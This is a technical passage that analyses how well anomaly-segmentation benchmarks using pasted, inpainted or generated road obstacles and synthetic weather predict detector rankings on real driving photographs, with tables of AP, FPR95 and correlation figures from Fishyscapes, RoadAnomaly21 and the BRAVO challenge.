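For these two sets, a is about 0.12, so a precision of 62% becomes 16%. AP averages precision over all levels of recall. Applying the formula to an AP gives the lowest AP the detector could have after the change, because the formula's curve bends upward, so variation in precision can only raise the average. The third column gives this minimum, calculated from the AP on FS Static. If a method's actual AP is lower, it must also have become worse at separating anomalous pixels from normal ones.

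| Method | AP, pasted | Minimum AP at 0.3% | AP, real | FPR95, pasted | FPR95, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flow, minimum over layers | 62.1 | 16.1 | 4.3 | 17.4 | 47.2 |
| Flow, weighted layers | 57.2 | 13.6 | 4.7 | 13.4 | 24.4 |
| Bayesian DeepLab | 48.7 | 10.0 | 9.8 | 15.5 | 38.5 |
| Void classifier | 45.0 | 8.8 | 10.3 | 19.4 | 22.1 |
| Nearest-neighbour density | 44.0 | 8.4 | 3.5 | 20.2 | 30.0 |
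| Flow, one layer | 40.9 | 7.5 | 3.0 | 21.3 | 32.9 |
| Dirichlet DeepLab | 31.3 | 5.1 | 34.3 | 84.6 | 47.4 |
| Entropy training on void pixels | 27.5 | 4.3 | 1.7 | 23.6 | 30.6 |
| Nearest-neighbour density by class | 15.8 | 2.2 | 0.8 | – | – |
| Softmax entropy | 15.4 | 2.1 | 2.9 | 39.8 | 44.8 |
| Maximum softmax probability | 12.9 | 1.7 | 1.8 | 39.8 | 44.8 |

The two softmax scores, the void classifier and Bayesian DeepLab end up close to the minimum or slightly above it, so the smaller share of anomalous pixels could explain their entire drop in AP. FPR95 rises by no more than five points for the softmax scores and the void classifier. It more than doubles for Bayesian DeepLab, so that method does get worse at high recall.

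The other six methods with a drop in AP reach less than half of the minimum. Five of them measure how rare a pixel's features are in the training data, and the sixth is the entropy training. The feature-based methods may do worse because the real images lack the paste traces that helped them on FS Static. But unfamiliar streets also produce rare features, and these methods compute their scores on a grid coarser than the image, which makes small obstacles harder to find. The AP values alone are not enough to separate these causes.

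Dirichlet DeepLab learns to predict a distribution over class probabilities that is sharp for familiar pixels and flat for void pixels. Blum and colleagues think it can distinguish an anomaly from a merely unfamiliar scene, which would explain its lead on the real images. But it also has the worst FPR95 on those images. They found that its training was often unstable, so another run might give a different result.

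Spearman's rank correlation between the two AP columns, calculated from the table, is

ρ = 1 − 6 · 78 / (11 · 120) ≈ 0.65

The rank correlation of 0.65 is somewhat higher than the 0.44 between the real sets RoadAnomaly21 and FS Lost & Found, but the difference means little with so few methods. An approximate 95% confidence interval for the 0.65 runs from about 0 to 0.9. The sum of squared rank differences is 78, of which Dirichlet DeepLab alone contributes 36, and without that method the correlation rises to 0.78. With FPR95 instead of AP, the correlation is 0.52 over the ten methods that have an FPR95 value.

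By this standard, the ranking from pasted objects was not clearly worse than one from a second real set would have been. It was still a poor guide to the best method. The winner on FS Static ranked fifth by AP on the real images and ninth of ten by FPR95.

### Forty networks on inpainted objects

Loiseau and colleagues made a similar comparison with inpainted objects and more models. They took the 40 segmentation networks from their test with painted cars and scored them on both the inpainted photographs and the real photographs of RoadAnomaly21. The networks range from the small MobileNetV3 to the large SegFormer-B5.

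None of these networks comes with an anomaly score, so Loiseau and colleagues derived two from the ordinary outputs. One was MaxLogit. The other was the entropy of the class probabilities,

H = −Σ p_k · log p_k

which is zero when the network is certain of one class and 2.9 when it gives all 19 classes the same probability. The made-up dog pixel from the first section has an entropy of 1.2, compared with 0.15 for the car.

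They measured agreement with Pearson's correlation, which is 1 when the real scores follow from the synthetic ones by an exact upward-sloping straight line. The results depend on what they compared:

- For the entropy on the anomalous objects alone, the correlation was 0.94, both with the 656 hand-picked images and with all 23,040.
- For complete detection metrics such as FPR95 and the area under the precision-recall curve, it was around 0.8 with the hand-picked images, whichever anomaly score they used.
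- With all the images, the correlations for these metrics were somewhat weaker.

Unlike the entropy result, the detection metrics also depend on how the network responds to normal background pixels. In the inpainted images, these pixels show Cityscapes streets, which are familiar to the networks. In RoadAnomaly21, they show roads from around the world, which Loiseau and colleagues note already confuse the weaker networks. This difference could explain why the correlation falls from 0.94 to about 0.8, and fits the argument that unfamiliar backgrounds affect scores on web photographs.

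The 0.94 correlation may also overstate how well the synthetic results match the real ones. Some networks are generally less certain than others and would have high entropy on almost any strange object, painted or real, so the correlation could partly reflect each network's general level of confidence. The correlation for the detection metrics is better evidence about a test set, because a detector also has to give normal pixels lower scores to do well on them.

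### What a correlation of 0.8 is worth

A correlation of 0.8 leaves 36% of the variance in the real scores unexplained (1 − 0.8² = 0.36). If the scores follow a bell curve, two randomly chosen networks rank in the same order on both test sets about 80% of the time.

Pearson's correlation also doesn't depend on the level of the scores. If every network scored 20 points higher on inpainted images than on real ones, the correlation would be 1. An engineer could fit a straight line to convert one score into the other, but only after testing some networks on real images.

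The wide range of networks makes agreement easier, since almost any reasonable test can tell MobileNetV3 from SegFormer-B5. For a group of models with only a fraction u of the original spread in synthetic scores, and the same scatter around the line, the correlation would be

r′ = ru / √(1 − r² + r²u²)

With r = 0.8, this gives 0.55 for half the spread and 0.41 for a third of the spread. Someone choosing among a few strong candidates should therefore expect a correlation well below 0.8.

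The 40 networks are not independent cases, because eight are versions of SegFormer and many others differ only in size. All the real photographs come from one test set, which has large objects. Loiseau and colleagues do not state whether they used its 100 test photographs, whose labels are private, or the ten additional ones with public labels.

The experiment's main limitation is that it included no purpose-built anomaly detectors, which may respond differently to generated texture. The result supports using inpainted images to test ordinary segmentation networks with simple scores, but it provides little evidence about the purpose-built detectors that dominate the benchmarks.

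### The BRAVO challenge

The 2024 BRAVO challenge included some of those detectors. The organizers scored nearly 100 submissions on six sets of images, including one with real anomalies from SMIYC and one with the 656 inpainted images that Loiseau and colleagues picked by hand. Vu and colleagues report a correlation of 0.69 between the submissions' summary scores on these two sets. Because the challenge reused Loiseau and colleagues' images, this result tests those images on new models but doesn't independently support inpainting in general.

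The summary score for the real photographs covers only anomaly detection and is the harmonic mean of AP, AuROC and 100 minus FPR95. The summary score for the inpainted images also covers the known pixels, including how accurately the model labels them and how well its confidence matches its accuracy. A model can therefore find every inpainted object and still get a low summary score on those images.

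Other correlations from the challenge show the effect of this mixture. The inpainted summary correlates more strongly with the summary for real night-time streets without anomalies (0.74) than with the summary for real anomalies (0.69). But the real-anomaly summary's correlations with the remaining sets are only −0.04 to 0.37, so its correlation with the inpainted summary probably reflects the models' ability to detect anomalies.

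In *First Place Solution to the ECCV 2024 BRAVO Challenge*, Kerssies, de Geus and Dubbelman (2024) describe the seven models they entered, six of them based on the general-purpose network DINOv2. The DINOv2 model with a Mask2Former decoder, which predicts a separate mask for each class, ranked first of the seven on real anomalies but sixth on the inpainted images.

This looks like a failure of the inpainted test, but a calculation from the published scores suggests otherwise. The challenge also gives each model an overall anomaly score, the harmonic mean of all six anomaly metrics, three from each set. If T is this overall score and R the score on real anomalies, the anomaly score I on the inpainted images follows from

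1/I = 2/T − 1/R

For the Mask2Former version, T is 92.1 and R is 94.4, so I is about 90. The last column of the table gives I, calculated the same way, for all seven models and for three versions of PixOOD, a detector that compares image features with those of known classes.

| Model | Real anomalies | Inpainted, full summary | Inpainted, anomalies only |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 giant, Mask2Former decoder | 94.4 | 64.3 | 90 |
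| DINOv2 large, small patches | 89.9 | 76.7 | 86 |
| DINOv2 large | 89.3 | 75.1 | 81 |
| DINOv2 giant | 88.2 | 74.7 | 79 |
| DINOv2 base | 87.9 | 74.0 | 76 |
| DINOv2 small | 83.1 | 68.6 | 61 |
| DeiT III small | 50.1 | 58.5 | 45 |
| PixOOD, DeepLab decoder | 74.9 | 56.4 | 94 |
| PixOOD, original | 66.7 | 49.4 | 97 |
| PixOOD, ResNet and DeepLab | 53.2 | 63.2 | 80 |

With the known pixels removed, the seven models rank in the same order on both sets. The Mask2Former version ranked sixth because its confidence on known pixels was poor, not because it missed the painted objects. Kerssies and colleagues also found that the models that detect anomalies best do not necessarily have the most reliable confidence on familiar classes.

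Kerssies and colleagues list 18 submissions, of which 17 have distinct anomaly scores. Over these 17, the rank correlation with the real set is 0.69 for the full inpainted summary and 0.72 for anomalies only. Without the five similar DINOv2 models that use a simple linear decoder, the correlation over the remaining twelve is 0.22 for the full summary and 0.75 for anomalies only. The inpainted images therefore seem to rank models reasonably well on anomaly detection, but this is harder to see from the full summary.

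Scores on synthetic images are less reliable for PixOOD. Its original version ranks first of the 17 models on inpainted anomalies but ninth on real ones. All three versions lose between 19 and 31 points on the real photographs, whereas the seven models of Kerssies and colleagues all gain. Unfamiliar streets are a likely cause, since PixOOD raises many false alarms away from the road, but PixOOD might also respond to the generated texture. In Fishyscapes, too, the methods whose scores on synthetic images were too high were mostly those that compare features with the training data.

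The challenge rules barred entrants from making extra training images with generative models, so the submissions could not have learned traces of inpainting from such images. A detector trained on inpainted anomalies might learn those traces and score higher on the inpainted set than its results on real photographs would justify.

### Recent detectors on pasted objects

Detectors have improved greatly since 2019, and most of the best now train on pasted objects. *Road-Aware Anomaly Segmentation with Query-Guided Polygons and CLIP in Autonomous Driving* compares 13 detectors on the two Fishyscapes sets. The last detector in the table is the paper's own, without its optional extra text prompts.

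| Detector | Trained on pasted objects | AP, FS Static | AP, FS Lost & Found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mask2Anomaly | Yes | 95.2 | 69.4 |
| RPL | Yes | 92.5 | 70.6 |
| PEBAL | Yes | 92.1 | 58.8 |
| DenseHybrid | Yes | 76.2 | 69.8 |
| RbA with example anomalies | Yes | 75.5 | 70.8 |
| Maximized Entropy | Yes | 72.9 | 41.3 |
| SynBoost | No | 66.4 | 60.6 |
| RbA | No | 59.1 | 61.0 |
| Maskomaly | No | 53.1 | 17.2 |
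| SML | No | 48.7 | 36.6 |
| MaxLogit | No | 28.0 | 18.8 |
| Maximum softmax probability | No | 14.2 | 6.0 |
| Road-aware detector | No | 65.4 | 67.4 |

The rank correlation over all 13, calculated from these figures, is 0.77. The two SMIYC tracks, both real sets in the same paper, agree about as well, with a rank correlation of 0.75 over ten detectors.

How well the synthetic and real scores agree depends on the type of detector. Their correlation is 0.79 among the seven detectors that did not train on pasted objects and 0.14 among the six that did. All six score higher than the other seven on FS Static, but on the real images SynBoost, RbA and the road-aware detector all beat PEBAL and Maximized Entropy. The paper attributes the six detectors' lead on FS Static to the dataset being synthetic, which fits the concern that training and test images share the same traces and object types.

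Neither correlation is precise, because one is based on six detectors and the other on seven. Five of the six detectors trained on pasted objects have an AP between 58 and 71 on the real images, so small changes in AP can easily change their order. PEBAL is the clearest case of a misleading score, since it beats DenseHybrid by 16 points on pasted objects but trails it by 11 on real ones.

### Scores close to the maximum

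The best detectors now score so high on FS Static that their scores are hardly useful for ranking them. Most papers use its 30 public images. If each image held one object of the same size, missing one object completely would lower a detector's AP by about three points. Mask2Anomaly scores 95.2 and the detector in *LARAD* scores 98.0, a difference that one missed object could roughly account for.

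The developers of that detector tried to prevent it from relying on traces of insertion. Alongside ordinary pasted objects, they trained it on Cityscapes objects moved onto the road, which match the street in texture but are in the wrong place. Its results still differ sharply between the two kinds of test image:

| Detector | AP, FS Static | FPR95, FS Static | AP, FS Lost & Found | FPR95, FS Lost & Found |
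|---|---|---|---|---|
| LARAD | 98.0 | 0.04 | 77.8 | 11.6 |
| UNO | 95.8 | 0.30 | 74.8 | 2.7 |
| Mask2Anomaly | 95.2 | 0.82 | 46.0 | 4.4 |

The models rank in the same order by AP on both sets, but LARAD has the lowest false positive rate on pasted objects and the highest on real ones. Its developers explain that it relies on scene layout and is less sensitive to very small, isolated obstacles. FS Static excludes very small objects, so this weakness could not have shown up there.

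Mask2Anomaly's AP on FS Lost & Found is 46.0 here and 69.4 in the longer table because the first was measured on the hidden images and the second on the public ones. Mixing the two can create a false difference between detectors. *Vision-Language Feature Alignment for Road Anomaly Segmentation* reports APs of 90.7 for VL-Anomaly and 90.4 for Mask2Anomaly on FS Static, and 69.5 and 46.0 on FS Lost & Found. The paper labels these results as coming from the public images, but its 46.0 for Mask2Anomaly matches the published result on the hidden ones. Against the public-image figure of 69.4, VL-Anomaly's lead would shrink to 0.1 points, so the comparison is not good evidence that FS Static hides real differences between detectors.

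PixOOD's results are also hard to compare. *LARAD* lists its AP on FS Lost & Found as 93.6, while Delić and colleagues report 40.6. De Martino and colleagues say that scoring usually covers only the road and sidewalk, so the higher figure may leave out most of the false alarms. A newer version of the detector could also explain some of the difference.

Researchers can still use FS Static to identify weak detectors, but not to choose among strong ones. That choice is also difficult with real images, because the rank correlation between the two SMIYC tracks is only 0.30 for the nine detectors that *LARAD* lists on both.

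### Photographing and inserting the same object

In all these comparisons, the synthetic and real images differ in more than whether the object was inserted. FS Lost & Found has smaller objects and different streets from FS Static, and RoadAnomaly21 has different streets from the inpainted images. A paired experiment could remove these differences. Researchers would photograph a street with a mattress on it, photograph it again without the mattress, and insert a picture of the same mattress into the second photo at the same place and size. Any change in a detector's response would come mainly from the insertion.

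The closest result is a control experiment by Loiseau and colleagues, in which networks responded similarly to painted and real cars. The experiment matched the class of object but not the individual car, its position or the street. Cars are also a familiar class, so the experiment does not test how detectors respond to unfamiliar ones.

Blum, Loiseau, Vu and their colleagues compare only scores for whole test sets, which do not show which objects a detector misses. Pairing would also let researchers take the objects a detector misses in real photographs and count how many it still misses when those objects are inserted into images. They could also vary one property at a time, for example by adding the missing shadow.

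### Synthetic weather

Research on weather has tested synthetic images in a similar way, but it measures how well networks label familiar classes. According to Loiseau and colleagues, *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori and colleagues, 2020) found that robustness to synthetic changes carries over little or not at all to natural ones.

In *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025) found more agreement for street scenes. They applied 15 simple image filters to Cityscapes photographs and compared many networks' results on these images with their results on real photographs taken in bad weather and at night. The correlation was 0.76 for the average over all filters and 0.87 for snow, but only 0.35 for fog. The frost filter predicted results in real fog better than the fog filter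 did, with a correlation of 0.68. A filter can therefore rank networks well without resembling the weather it stands for, and the average over all filters can correlate well even when the filter for one condition does not.

Loiseau and colleagues generated entire streets from Cityscapes label maps and tested the same 40 networks on them. The correlation with results on real images was 0.85 for night, 0.86 for rain, 0.85 for snow and 0.77 for fog. A larger generative model raised the fog correlation to 0.89.

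Loiseau and colleagues also checked how well ordinary Cityscapes photographs predict the same results. For fog, the photographs reached a correlation of 0.78, so the first set of generated images added nothing. For night, the generated images had more than twice the correlation of the photographs. They report no such baseline for anomalies, so it is unclear how close a simple measure of network quality would have come to the 0.8 correlation for inpainted objects.

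Correlations for individual classes were much less consistent. They were between 0.61 and 0.78 for cars in all four conditions and on Indian streets, but 0.03 for walls in fog and −0.16 for bicycles on Indian streets. The generated images could be used to rank whole networks, but for some classes they gave almost no information about which network would fail.
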